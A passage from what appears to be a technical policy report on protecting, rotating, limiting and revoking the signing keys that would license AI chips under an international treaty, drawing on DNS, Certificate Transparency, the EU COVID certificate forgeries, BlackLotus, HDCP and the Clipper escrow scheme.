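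KERI, a system for digital identities, builds the standby key into every rotation. Its users generate the next key before they need it and publish only its fingerprint. In a version for chips, the trust anchor would consist of the current public key and the fingerprint of its successor. To rotate, the states would reveal the successor, sign with it and supply the fingerprint of the key after that. A thief who had stolen only the current key could issue licenses but couldn't take over the chips, because the thief would have no key that matched the fingerprint. The chip would need either writable memory or a hardwired list of fingerprints and a fuse counter.

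A standby key can become unusable if it waits for years. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, ICANN generated a successor to the root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs that held it had reached the end of their support. ICANN made another in 2024, but states couldn't do the same if the chips already had the abandoned key's fingerprint. They would therefore need a way to move a standby key between devices and would have to test it now and then.

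### Getting the new key into the chips

A genuine replacement still has to reach the chips. Honest owners would install it because the states would stop signing with the old key, and chips that still relied on that key would run out of allowance. Forged licenses would keep the chips of the thief's customers working, so those customers would not install it.

The only remote remedy is for the chips' trust in the licensing key to expire unless the standby authority renews it. The DNS works similarly. At ceremonies usually held four times a year, according to IANA, the root key signs the working keys for the next three months. A thief who stole only a working key could not use it after those signatures expired. But regular renewal would require the standby authority to sign several times a year, giving intruders more opportunities. The chips would also need a reliable clock. Petrie and Aarne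 include accurate timekeeping among flexHEG's requirements, while Petrie's security blocks count operations instead of days.

Technicians could also load the new key in person, through a port that doesn't depend on the old one. If each server held eight chips and took ten minutes, a million chips would take about 21,000 hours, or a year's work for twelve people. The labor would be cheap, but getting permission to enter would be difficult, because a state that had stolen a quorum of key shares wouldn't let inspectors into the data centers where it was using them. The port would also be dangerous, since the owner of a data center has more time alone with the chips than any inspector. Opening it would have to require a separate secret, which the states would need to guard as carefully as a standby key.

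These comparisons are inferences, as nobody has built any of these recovery methods for AI chips.

| Recovery method | Main cost | Whom it empowers | Effect on the thief's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby key, used only after a theft | A second set of vaults, devices and custodians | Any group of states large enough to refuse the replacement | None, if the owner doesn't install the new key |
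| Standby authority that renews the licensing key | The same, plus regular ceremonies and a clock in each chip | Any group large enough to refuse a renewal, which could stop every chip | Stolen key stops working within months |
| Manufacturer's firmware key | Little, since it already exists | The manufacturer and the government that can compel it | None, if the owner doesn't install the update |
| Physical access | Inspectors and technicians at every site | States that host many chips | None without the host's consent |
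| Replacement of the chips | About $30 billion per million chips, at an assumed $30,000 each | The manufacturer and the states that control its exports | None, unless someone seizes the old chips |

If the trust anchor is in firmware that the manufacturer signs, as in Petrie's 2024 scheme, the manufacturer can replace the key that the chips trust, whether or not the treaty mentions this power. States that don't want one company, and its government, to have that power would have to require their own signatures on firmware as well.

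### States that refuse to sign

ICANN manages the root key itself, so the DNS provides no evidence about how a rotation would go if a participant wanted to stop it. As with a refresh, a state that has stolen shares has a reason to refuse to take part. A state might also refuse in order to win a concession, or because the new key would be used to expel it.

The recovery quorum determines how easily a state that has stolen the licensing key can block its own eviction. With five states and a quorum of three, three states have to refuse, so the thief needs two allies. If the quorum is four, it needs only one, and if all five must sign, it needs none. A higher quorum makes the standby key harder to steal, but it also protects a member that has already stolen the licensing key. Three out of five looks better for evicting a thief, although a member could then capture the standby key as well by stealing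 two other shares.

The Update Framework requires a quorum of both the old and the new groups to approve a replacement key, which gives states another opportunity to block it. If five states with a quorum of three hand over to seven with a quorum of five, any three members of either group can stop the change. If the old group must be unanimous, a state can veto its own expulsion.

A treaty that sets dates for rotations, as for refreshes, would also have to specify what the chips do if a date passes without enough signatures. If they keep accepting the old key, a state that has stolen it gains from every delay. If they stop, any group large enough to block the rotation can shut down all the chips, including those of states that had signed. The states could compromise on a grace period of a few months, during which the chips would accept the old key only for smaller runs. This would require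 hardware that can measure the size of a run, as flexHEG is meant to, and a size limit that the old key cannot be used to raise.

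## Limiting each key to one run, period or batch of chips

Replacing a stolen key takes time, and a state that benefits from the theft can obstruct the replacement. States would depend less on quick replacement if they limited each key to one training run, a short period, or a fraction of the world's AI chips.

### A copied license and a copied key

A thief gains very little from a copied license in Petrie's off-switch. The license is valid only for one security block's 128-bit nonce, so it can only give that block the allowance its owner had already requested.

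A thief could save old licenses and wait for a block to generate a nonce that matches one of them. Petrie calculates the odds of a match for a million chips over five years. His inputs give about 3.65 trillion licenses (the total he prints is ten times too high), so the chance that a new nonce matches an old license is about 1 in 10²⁶. If a thief had saved every license and had a billion blocks each generating a new nonce every second, the first match would take about 3 billion years on average.

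Stealing a licensed chip doesn't help much either. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs the chip loses any unused allowance.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign a license for any nonce, but an intruder who uses the signing device for one night without copying the key can sign only for nonces that exist that night. Petrie also describes blocks without a random number generator, which form the nonce from an identity number and a count of the licenses used so far. Those nonces are predictable, so the same intruder could spend the night signing licenses that the blocks would not need until years later.

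### Two billion signatures a day

At Petrie's assumed rate of 2,000 licenses a day for each chip, a million chips would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If officials spent one second on each request, every approving state would need about 23,000 officials on duty at all times.

Other designs would need fewer signatures. If each chip had one guarantee processor that needed a monthly license, a million chips would send about 33,000 requests a day. States could also use a hash tree, a standard method for covering many messages with one signature. One signature could cover a billion nonces, and each license would include about 30 hashes to prove that its nonce was among them. Officials could easily sign twice a day, but they would have to trust the computer that collected the nonces.

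They couldn't check its work by looking at the nonces, because a random nonce doesn't show which chip it came from and Petrie's main block holds no secret that could prove its identity. So an owner could apparently submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of those from idle approved chips. The authorizer could limit how many licenses each customer received but not which chips used them.

The quorum therefore has to delegate routine licensing to a computer with its own key. That key has to be available all day, which makes it an easier target than shares in an offline vault. In Petrie's 2024 scheme, the regulator signs the licenses and the chip manufacturers can distribute them from their existing servers. The signing computer then doesn't have to deal with customers directly, though their requests still have to reach it.

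### A key for each run

The states can limit the delegated key by signing a certificate for it. After approving a run, the quorum would sign a certificate containing the public half of a new run key, a list of chips, a compute limit and an expiry date. A license server would use the run key to sign the daily licenses and attach the certificate to each one. Each chip would check the certificate against the quorum's public key, and then the license against the run key.

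That such certificates could be used for AI training is an inference, but the construction is old. Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2002), in *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes*, call the basic version folklore and say it is widely used. In their version, a master key certifies a new signing key for each period, such as a day. They warn that the certificate must name the period, because otherwise a thief could reuse it in another period. For the same reason, a run certificate would have to include all of the run's limits. Checking two signatures takes twice the work of checking one, but a chip that stores a valid certificate needs to check it only once.

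*The Hierarchy of Key Evolving Signatures and a Characterization of Proxy Signatures* (Malkin, Obana and Yung, 2004) examines schemes in which a signer lets someone else sign within stated limits. A signer may also delegate to itself, for example by putting a limited key on a laptop before a trip. Malkin, Obana and Yung found that in some earlier schemes the laptop's key was the same as the signer's ordinary key, so a thief could use it without the limits. If the states ran the license server themselves, they would also be delegating to themselves and could repeat this mistake, so they should generate a new key for every run and never use it for anything else.

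The limits in a certificate work only if the chip can enforce them.

| Limit | What the chip needs |
|---|---|
| Only the listed chips | An identity number that the owner can't change |
| Total compute | A counter that keeps its value when the power is off |
| Expiry date | A clock that the owner can't stop or turn back |
| Only the approved training run | Hardware that can inspect the work |

Petrie's main security block has none of these. A thief with a run key could attach the key's certificate to licenses for any chip that trusts the quorum, and the security blocks would accept those licenses indefinitely. Run keys would therefore need something more like the flexHEG guarantee processor, which is meant to have an accurate clock and access to the chip's workload. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might also permit only particular model weights or workloads.

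Suppose the chips can enforce the limits, the quorum approves a run on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and someone steals the run key on day 60. An outsider with no access to those chips gains nothing. But if the states had just decided that the model was dangerous and stopped issuing daily licenses, the company doing the training could use the key to keep its chips working until day 90, gaining 3 million chip-days, unless the states revoked the key sooner.

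The states could reduce this risk by approving each run one week at a time. A stolen run key would then work for at most seven more days. If 20 large runs were under way at once, the quorum would have to sign only 20 certificates a week, few enough for officials to examine each one.

With certificates that short, the states might give the run key to the company. They would lose the ability to stop a run in the middle of a week, but they would have no license server for a thief to break into, and an isolated data center could issue its own daily licenses. If a week's delay in stopping a run is acceptable, a separate license server may not be worth the risk.

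A stolen quorum key is much worse than a stolen run key, because the thief could certify new run keys at will, for any chips and with any compute limit. Certificates also undo some of the protection that random nonces give. An intruder who could use the quorum's signing devices for one night could sign a single certificate that expires in ten years. Chips could refuse certificates valid for more than a month, but the intruder could sign 120 one-month certificates in advance, one for each month.

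### Confining a stolen key in time

Cryptographers have designed signature schemes that limit the damage from a stolen key to certain periods without changing the public key. These schemes would suit chips with a hardwired trust anchor.

*A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a way to protect the periods before a theft. At the end of each period, the signer computes a new private key from the old one, using a calculation that is hard to reverse, and erases the old key. The calculation involves squaring numbers. Modulo 77, for example, 5 becomes 25, then 9, then 4. Squaring 25 to get 9 is easy, but getting back to 25 requires finding a square root. With numbers of realistic size, that is as hard as factoring the modulus.

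A thief who steals the current key can calculate every later key the same way the signer does. Forward security is therefore little help against a thief who wants to run chips next month, though it would protect the record of past approvals. A company that trained a model illegally last year couldn't use a newly stolen key to forge an approval with last year's date. Old backups would be especially dangerous, because a key from 2031 would reveal every key after it.

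Key-insulated signatures also protect future periods, by using two devices. An exposed device signs with a temporary key, while a physically secure one stores a master key and helps produce each new temporary key. A thief who steals the temporary key for May can forge signatures for May but not for April or June. *Key-Insulated Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Dodis et al., 2002) first developed the idea for encryption.

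One of their signature schemes uses the same mathematics as Shamir's secret sharing. In simplified form, the points on the line 7 + 3*x* become the keys for different days instead of the shares of different states. The signing device's key is 10 on day 1. For day 2, the secure device sends the slope, 3, which the signing device adds to its key to get 13, or 2 modulo 11. A thief needs the keys for two days to work out the line and calculate the others. Protecting against more thefts requires a curve of higher degree and a longer public key. For the scheme to withstand the theft of 30 daily keys, a chip would have to store 31 public values for the curve.

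The certificate method doesn't have this limit. However many temporary keys a thief steals, the keys for other periods remain safe, because the signer generates each one separately. But a thief who steals the master key can certify keys for any period. Dodis and colleagues therefore propose a stronger version in which the signing device also has its own permanent key and adds a second signature to every message. For AI chips, a thief with the quorum's key would then also need the license server's permanent key. The chip would have to check up to three signatures for each license.

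The secure device must also verify that requests come from the right signer. If the license server authenticates with a stored password, a thief who copies the password can request next month's key. Officials should therefore confirm in person that a new run key comes from the genuine server before they certify it.

*SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) deals with a thief who breaks into both devices at different times. In its intrusion-resilient signature scheme, the secure device, called the home base, regularly sends the signer a message that refreshes the secrets on both devices. A secret stolen from one device before a refresh doesn't work with a secret stolen from the other afterwards. A thief who has both secrets at the same time can forge signatures for all later periods, but not for earlier ones unless the thief had also stolen the signing keys for them.

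For example, suppose that a scheme has 12 monthly periods and someone steals a signing key in May.

| Scheme | What the thief steals | Months the thief can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Signing key | All 12 |
| Forward-secure | Signing key | May to December |
| Key-insulated | Signing key | May |
| Key-insulated | Signing key in May and master key in August | All 12 |
| Intrusion-resilient | Signing key in May and home base's secret in August, with a refresh in between | May |
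| Intrusion-resilient | Both secrets in May | May to December |

These limits depend on the chip having the correct month. Dodis and colleagues assume that everyone in the system knows the current period. If the owner of a chip can hold its clock at May, a stolen May key works forever. A nonce doesn't solve the problem, because it proves only that someone signed the license after the chip requested it. The chip could send its nonce to a separate time service and receive a signed date, but that service's key would then need protection too.

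If a thief copies everything the states use to sign, no scheme in the table can prevent the thief from forging future signatures, since the thief can then do whatever the states can. Preventing this requires a secret stored elsewhere, such as a standby key. States could perhaps divide both the signing and the storage of that secret among several agencies. *ProSiBIR* (Atzemoglou and Malkin, 2007) extends intrusion-resilient signatures to several signers and several home bases, which is closer to a quorum of states than the original arrangement with one of each.

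For chips, ordinary certificates still look like the best choice because they need only ordinary signatures. Itkis and Reyzin's scheme relies on mathematics related to RSA, an older type of signature, so a circuit built to check ECDSA signatures couldn't check theirs. The quorum would also sign so few certificates that it could use hash-based keys that each work only once.

### A key for each batch of chips

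Suppose the manufacturer divides a million chips into ten batches, each with its own key, as Petrie suggests. A thief who stole one key could then unlock at most a tenth of the chips. But if each state stored its shares of all ten keys in one vault, the thief would probably take the shares of every key. Batch keys help most when different custodians hold them on different devices.

Batch keys also help if the trust anchor is hardwired. Nobody can rotate the key in such a chip, but the manufacturer can put a new key in the next batch. A stolen key then loses value as the older chips drop out of frontier use, which Petrie and Aarne estimate takes about three or four years. Every new hardwired key requires a change to the masks used to print the chip, which suggests one batch a year rather than one for each customer.

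A thief might also look for chips that match the stolen key. Smugglers would pay more for chips from the compromised batch, and a state could ask a friendly data center to swap some. Mixing batches in every data center would prevent a thief from unlocking an entire site with one key, but it would not prevent this trading.

Manufacturers could instead put different keys in different blocks of the same chip. If half the blocks trusted one key and half trusted another, the thief would need both, because the chip can't work properly when half its blocks have stopped. Petrie recommends mixing designs and algorithms in a similar way to protect against a flaw in any one of them. Extending this to keys is an inference from that recommendation. It would have the same drawback as a high quorum, because an attacker who destroyed either key would disable every chip.

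Some of Petrie's backup designs limit a secret to a single block. In one, each block shares its own 256-bit secret with the authorizer, which uses it to answer the block's nonce. A billion blocks would require a 32-gigabyte database, so a thief would have to copy far more than the 32 bytes of a typical key share. But the database would have to be available for daily licensing, and it would be harder to divide among states than a signing key.

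Another design uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authorizer also knows, and each nonce selects 50 of them. For a billion blocks, the authorizer's database would be 1.25 terabytes, so a slow connection would delay a thief. But in this design copied licenses help a thief, because each one reveals part of the secret. After about 100 licenses, a thief might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new license. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second. He would therefore license these blocks monthly rather than daily.

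### How long a license should last

A short license limits what a thief gains from forging one and lets the states stop a run sooner, but it gives owners more work and less time to repair a broken connection. Petrie's licenses would last for days. The flexHEG reports discuss longer periods, but mainly for updates to the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest the first versions of the rules might last only a month, so the approvers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last, for example, three months, and the approvers could shorten the period again if AI began to develop very fast.

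Three months seems too long for permission to train to last. As Petrie and Aarne point out, an owner whose license lasts three months can ignore a new rule for that long, and large training runs may take only several months. The states could let the rules last three months while renewing each run's certificate every week.

Frequent renewal is hardest for data centers with no outside connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data flow only one way, so licenses could come in without any risk of secrets leaving by the same route. But Petrie's security blocks also need to send nonces out, so a data diode isn't enough for them. He estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kilobytes per chip for each license, and notes that sending them out may worry the owners of isolated data centers. With two licenses a day, 100,000 chips would send out about 2 gigabytes a day. A spy who disguised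 stolen model weights as nonces would need at least 500 days to remove a terabyte, and the blocks whose nonces the spy had replaced would stop working.

Owners can also save up permission to use later, when the states may have stopped granting it. In Petrie's 2024 scheme, the chip doesn't generate nonces, so its owner can keep unused licenses. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators ask for proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses. Nonces prevent owners from storing licenses, but since each license adds to the chip's total allowance, an owner might build up a large one by requesting several licenses in a row. The block could cap the allowance, or the license server could keep count of licenses.

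If a chip measures time by counting its own cycles, its owner can also save a license for later. A three-month license would still be unused after the chip sat idle for three months. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk. A real-time clock would solve the problem more directly, because the license would expire whether or not the chip was working. But the clock would have to keep running while the chip was in storage, and the chip should treat a dead battery as an expired license.

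Power failures make long licenses less convenient. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance, so its owner needs a new license after every crash. In the 2024 scheme, an owner could falsely report a crash to get a spare license. That scheme may also have to record each used license in fuses, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits, each license would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to run for five years, and every crash would use up a license.

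## Detecting forged authorizations and revoking keys

Short-lived and narrow keys reduce what a thief can do, but the states still have to notice a theft before they can respond to it. They can't detect a forgery from the license alone, because a license signed with a stolen quorum of key shares passes the same check as a genuine one. Evidence of forgery has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of what the states approved or of what the chips did.

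### A public log of approvals

Websites have had the same problem. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued more than 500 false certificates, which browsers accepted as genuine. Google engineers later developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence that they were logged.

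States could require training runs to be logged the way web certificates are, though this is an inference from web practice. The log's operator would add each run certificate to a hash tree and sign the top hash. The chip's owner would then supply the certificate with a proof that the tree contains it. For a tree with a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Anyone who has kept an older top hash can check that the operator has not removed or changed any earlier entry.

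A thief with a quorum of shares would have to publish each forged certificate in the log to use it, even if the thief had copied the raw keys and signed on their own computer. The log would suit run certificates, since 20 a week is about 1,000 a year, few enough to examine, but nobody could examine billions of daily licenses.

A dishonest log operator could sign a second tree that includes the forged certificate and show it only to the thief's chips, which can't compare it with the public one. To make this harder, each state could run an independent witness that signs a new tree's top hash only if that tree extends the last one it signed, and chips could require signatures from several witnesses. States would need to keep the witness keys in separate vaults from the licensing shares, or a thief might take both.

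Someone must also read the log to detect a forged certificate. To allow time for this, chips could wait three days after a certificate enters the log before accepting it. Honest companies could avoid most of the delay by applying in advance. The chips would need a reliable clock, and each state would have to compare the new entries with its own records during those three days.

With a multisignature, the entry lists the states that supposedly signed, and any of them can object. A threshold signature doesn't show who signed, so the states have to count denials. If five states have a quorum of three and three of them truthfully deny taking part, at most two could have signed, and the certificate is a forgery. A member that stole the shares could falsely claim to have signed, but it would need two other states to claim that they signed too.

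If exactly three states signed a genuine certificate, any one of them could also make it look forged by falsely denying that it had signed. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that a state signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. A state could still hide a device. It would be simpler for each state to record its approval in the log, signed with a separate key, before helping to sign the certificate.

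### Comparing licenses with use

States could also compare the work they approved with the work the chips did. If they approved 6 million chip-days and the chips' records add up to 7 million, someone may have used forged licenses. Petrie suggests proof of license use as a measure against hoarding, and this proof could also reveal licenses that nobody issued.

The comparison would have to be very accurate. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a data center with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If its owner hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden part would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gloria Z also suggests monitoring electricity use and network traffic, so that a cheat would have to falsify several measurements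 consistently.

Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's hardware key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid chip reports without the chip. An undeclared data center sends no reports at all, so comparison works best against a company that exceeds its approved limit at a known site.

### Numbered signatures

Aarne and Petrie propose signing devices that number each message, but leave the details to further research. Checking the numbers against a log might expose an intruder as well as a state that signs two conflicting updates. If the log contains messages 1 to 41 and message 43 from State 2's device, the device has signed a message 42 that nobody has published. Someone may have broken in and used the device.

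A thief who signs with the raw key outside the device leaves no gap in the device's numbering, because the device's counter doesn't move. If the device later gives a message the same number as a forged one, anyone who has seen both has proof that something is wrong, but a chip in the thief's data center receives only the forged one. Numbering therefore adds little protection against this thief unless chips also require proof that each message was logged.

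Backups complicate the numbering because two legitimate devices with the same key could both sign a message numbered 43, so each would need its own range of numbers. A device restored from an old backup might also repeat numbers and cause a false alarm. With a threshold signature, the states would have to put their numbers in the message before signing, because the finished signature has no separate part for each state.

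### The forged COVID certificates of 2021

The European Union's COVID certificates show how misuse of one state's power to sign can affect other states. Each country signed certificates with its own keys, and from July 2021 a central gateway distributed the public keys for checking them. The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* reports that a code that worked in one member state worked in all 27, and that a seller on a hacker forum offered working codes in any name for €300.

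On October 26, 2021, people found a valid certificate for Adolf Hitler, and others turned up for Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob Squarepants. Many observers assumed that someone had stolen a private key. Two days later the European Commission told Threatpost (2021) that the keys were safe and that someone holding or misusing valid credentials for national IT systems had apparently generated the certificates. The breach may have begun in North Macedonia, according to The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes*.

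Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* explains why this distinction determines the remedy. If an intruder has misused the signing system, its operators can take it offline and use their records to find and cancel the false certificates. If the intruder has the key, they can forge any number of certificates, and the operators have no complete record of them. The intruder can also backdate the forgeries, so rejecting only certificates dated after the theft doesn't work. The issuer has to revoke the key, which also invalidates every genuine certificate signed with it.

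A certificate that the official system would not have signed, such as one dated far in the past, suggests a stolen key. For AI chips, a similar clue might be a license for more computing than the states' signing devices allow.

Revoking the key could have affected 278 million people, according to a security executive quoted by Threatpost. The member states instead agreed to block two EU Covid certificates. On October 28, 2021, Threatpost found that the official Italian and German apps still accepted the one in Hitler's name. The system appeared to have no way to cancel individual certificates. The Commission adopted cross-border revocation lists on March 21, 2022. By then countries had issued more than 1.7 billion certificates, of which only a marginal proportion were fraudulent, according to Agence Europe's *European system to identify fake EU Covid certificates* (2022).

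A single forged certificate for a frontier training run could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, whereas a vaccination scheme can survive a few forgeries. But AI authorization involves far fewer certificates, so the valid ones are easier to list. Educated Guesswork considers publishing fingerprints of all valid vaccination certificates so that people could keep using them after the key is revoked. For Poland's nearly 40 million people, the list would take hundreds of megabytes, too much for the app. A year of training run certificates would need about 1,000 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes. After a theft, the states could sign such a list with the standby key and let genuine runs continue.

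Neither a log nor a list can show that a signer was deceived, because a signature obtained by deception is recorded like any other. In Germany, the institute that issued the digital certificates received almost no data to check requests against. A security expert told DW that a pharmacy that asked for a certificate for Donald Duck would probably have got one.

### Getting a revocation to the chips

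States can't rely on a stolen key to sign the revocation list, because the thief could sign a rival list that cancels everyone else's licenses. They can still use it to sign a message revoking the key itself, because a chip has good reason to stop trusting the key whether the owners or a thief signed that message. The Domain Name System revokes its root keys this way. But a thief with a quorum of key shares could use such a message to stop every chip, so the states would need a replacement key ready.

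Other revocations should come from the standby key or another key that the thief doesn't have. Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022), countries should not be able to revoke one another's certificates. This protects each country from the others, but an AI agreement would also have to deal with a state that benefits from a theft and won't revoke anything. A quorum of the other states would need the power to revoke in its place.

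The revocation list also has to reach the chips, including disconnected ones, and their owners could block a plain stop command. Petrie and Aarne instead put the instruction in a license the owner wants. Each license states a minimum version of the chip's rules, and a chip with an older version stops until its owner installs the update. A license could also require a minimum version of the revocation list, such as list 18. Owners could bring the license and the list into an isolated data center on a storage device.

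This works for honest owners and for anyone who depends on genuine licenses. But a thief who can forge licenses writes a lower number, and the chip never receives list 18. To prevent this, the chip would have to require a recent statement of the latest list number, signed with a key that the thief doesn't have. If the chip stops when the statement is more than a week old, its owner gains only a week by withholding the next one.

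That statement amounts to a second license from a separate authority, with a second key to guard. The chip also needs secure memory to store the highest list number it has received, or the owner could reload an old list. Petrie's main security block has no such memory.

The states can stop renewing a weekly certificate, so a revocation list is worth keeping only when a week is too long to wait or when the thief has the quorum's key and can renew certificates. Expiry also keeps lists short. The EU's lists carry expiry dates, after which the gateway deletes them, and chips could likewise discard entries for expired certificates.

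### Revoking one state's key or the whole key

With a multisignature, chips can reject one stolen key and still accept the rest. The table shows how revoking keys without replacing them affects a group of five with a quorum of three.

| Keys revoked | Keys left | Keys an outsider must steal | States that can block a license by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
| One | 4 | 3 | Any 2 |
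| Two | 3 | 3 | Any 1 |
| Three | 2 | Forgery impossible | Nobody can sign |

Revoking State 2's key also affects certificates already in use. Five states can form ten groups of three, and State 2 belongs to six of them. If the chips recheck old certificates, any certificate signed by one of these six groups will have only two valid signatures and stop working until another state signs. A certificate signed by all five states would still have four valid signatures, so it makes sense to collect more signatures than the quorum requires.

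A threshold key can't be divided this way. Once a thief has a quorum of shares, the states have to revoke the one public key that every chip trusts. This invalidates every certificate signed with it, including those of states that guarded their shares well. Without a list of exceptions, the chips stop until they receive a replacement key.

### BlackLotus and a list with little space

Computers with Secure Boot keep a list of revoked startup programs and certificates. In 2020, the response to BootHole, a flaw in a widely used startup program, added 150 program fingerprints and three certificates to that list. The developers of shim, which helps Linux start under Secure Boot, calculated that these entries used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available for the list.

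BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling for $5,000 by October 2022, used a different flaw to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old Windows startup programs still had valid signatures and Microsoft had not put them on the revocation list. BlackLotus therefore brought an old program with it. The security firm ESET confirmed in March 2023 that the malware worked even on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

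Microsoft released a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default because it could prevent computers from starting from older recovery disks and backups. It first planned to enforce the revocation in early 2024, then said enforcement would not begin before January 2026, four years after the original fix. Part of the remedy is to revoke a 2011 Microsoft certificate. This takes only one revocation entry but blocks every startup program that relies on the certificate, including those without the flaw.

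BlackLotus involved no stolen key, but genuine old firmware with a flaw could cause the same trouble in AI chips. The shim developers dealt with the lack of space by giving programs generation numbers, so that a computer can reject everything below a stated number. Petrie and Aarne's minimum version number does the same. The delay is harder to fix, because states might postpone a revocation, as Microsoft did, if it would stop thousands of honest owners' chips.

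### HDCP and the published master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Each device has secret keys and a 40-bit identity number that contains exactly 20 ones. Discs and broadcasts can carry a signed list of revoked identities, which players store. If a pirate extracts the keys from one television and builds copying devices with them, the list can block the television's identity.

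In September 2010 someone published the HDCP master key, from which the licensing body calculated the keys for every device. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine. How it leaked is unknown, but researchers had shown in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct it.

Anyone with the master key could calculate working keys for any of about 138 billion identities. Revoking an identity was now pointless, because a pirate could switch to another or copy the identity of an honest customer's television. The revocation lists were still authentic, since they were signed with a different key.

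A thief with the quorum's key could certify new run keys faster than updated revocation lists reached the AI chips. Lists of revoked certificates help against stolen run keys and misused signing systems, but after a theft of the quorum's key, the states have to revoke that key itself.

### Would a robbed state admit it?

DigiNotar discovered its break-in on July 19, 2011, but didn't tell browser makers or the public. The break-in became public in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a false Google certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar and it went bankrupt in September, so a company in its position had good reason to hope that a break-in would go unnoticed.

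Suppose a state would lose two weeks of training by admitting a theft, and the equivalent of 100 weeks if someone forged an authorization. Admitting the theft benefits that state only if it thinks the thief has more than a 2% chance of reaching the quorum. If all five states would lose 100 weeks each, admission benefits the group at any chance above 0.4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state could stay silent when the others would want to know. If three states each stayed silent because they thought one lost share was harmless, enough shares would be missing to form a quorum.

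Admitting a theft could also damage a state's reputation. Aarne and Petrie expect trust to be hard to rebuild after a state breaks an agreement, because one secret data center suggests there may be others. They think the state could compensate by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A state whose share was stolen hasn't broken the agreement, but other states can't easily tell whether the share was stolen or secretly given to an ally. They might demand similar inspections, so the state might prefer not to report the theft.

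A treaty could make it less damaging for a state to admit a theft. The EU's revocation lists omit the reason a country canceled a certificate. Similarly, any state could have the right to request an early share refresh, or to replace its own multisignature key, without giving a reason. If states did this routinely, a request after a theft would attract little attention. The treaty could also guarantee that the affected state's data centers keep running on the other states' signatures, which would avoid most of the two-week disruption.

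A state whose share was stolen would still take a risk by hiding the theft. Aarne and Petrie expect participants to use their intelligence agencies to look for violations, so another state may learn of the theft anyway. But that state might also keep quiet, to protect its source or because it wants to use the stolen share.

### False claims of theft

If one state's report of a theft were enough to suspend licensing, any state could veto everyone's training, whatever the quorum. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates, which would disable everyone else's chips. A state could achieve the same result by falsely reporting a theft, and it would appear to be acting responsibly.

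With a multisignature, a state that falsely reports its own key stolen mostly hurts itself, since the others can continue without it. But it can also invalidate certificates it has already signed, which it couldn't do by refusing to sign new ones. To prevent this, chips could keep accepting certificates logged before the report until they expire, which would take at most a week if the states renew them weekly. A forged certificate already in the log would then also work for up to a week, unless the states revoked it separately.

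The states could require proof before revoking a threshold key, such as a signed certificate that they never approved. One state can't fake this proof alone, because signing takes a quorum. With a quorum of three out of five, three states could fake it, but they could already stop all licensing by refusing to sign. With a quorum of two out of five, two states could fake a theft and stop all licensing, although blocking it by refusing to sign would take four. Requiring proof therefore gives colluding states no extra power as long as the quorum is a majority.

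A real theft may leave no such proof. The thief might not have used the key yet, and the victims might know of the theft only from a spy whose identity they have to protect. In that case the states could rotate the key early, with a short overlap during which a thief could still use the old key. A false report would make the states rotate the key and every data center update unnecessarily, so a treaty would have to limit how often one state could demand an early rotation.

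## Which domestic agency holds a state's share

The safety of a state's key share depends on the office that guards it, which may also have to report thefts, erase old shares and join every refresh on time. The published designs for AI chips give little guidance on which office this should be, so the assignments suggested below are inferences, drawn partly from older systems in which governments had to choose custodians for secret keys.

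### What a custodian needs

The office holding the share must keep out foreign spies and watch its own staff, since a disloyal custodian like John Walker can go undetected for years. It also needs the legal power to refuse applications. If the law obliged it to sign every complete application, the state couldn't use its vote to stop a dangerous run. The office must keep working through elections, emergencies and perhaps a coup. It should also have nothing to gain from the runs it approves; otherwise, a defense ministry could end up judging its own application.

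Speed matters less than it does for nuclear weapons. With about 20 certificates a week, officials could spend hours on each one. If a state can't sign for a week, the others can keep signing without it, unless the treaty requires unanimity.

Few agencies meet all these conditions. Spy agencies probably have the best vaults, but they also have a strong interest in what rivals do with AI. A state can partly avoid this problem by having one body guard the share and another decide when to use it. The guard keeps the signing device, checks that an instruction is genuine, and signs. The decision-maker studies the training run and does not handle the device.

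### Clipper's two escrow agents

The US government divided the work in roughly this way for the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes how the government split each chip's unique 80-bit key between two custodians, called escrow agents. These were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. Smid managed the program and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so neither was independent of it.

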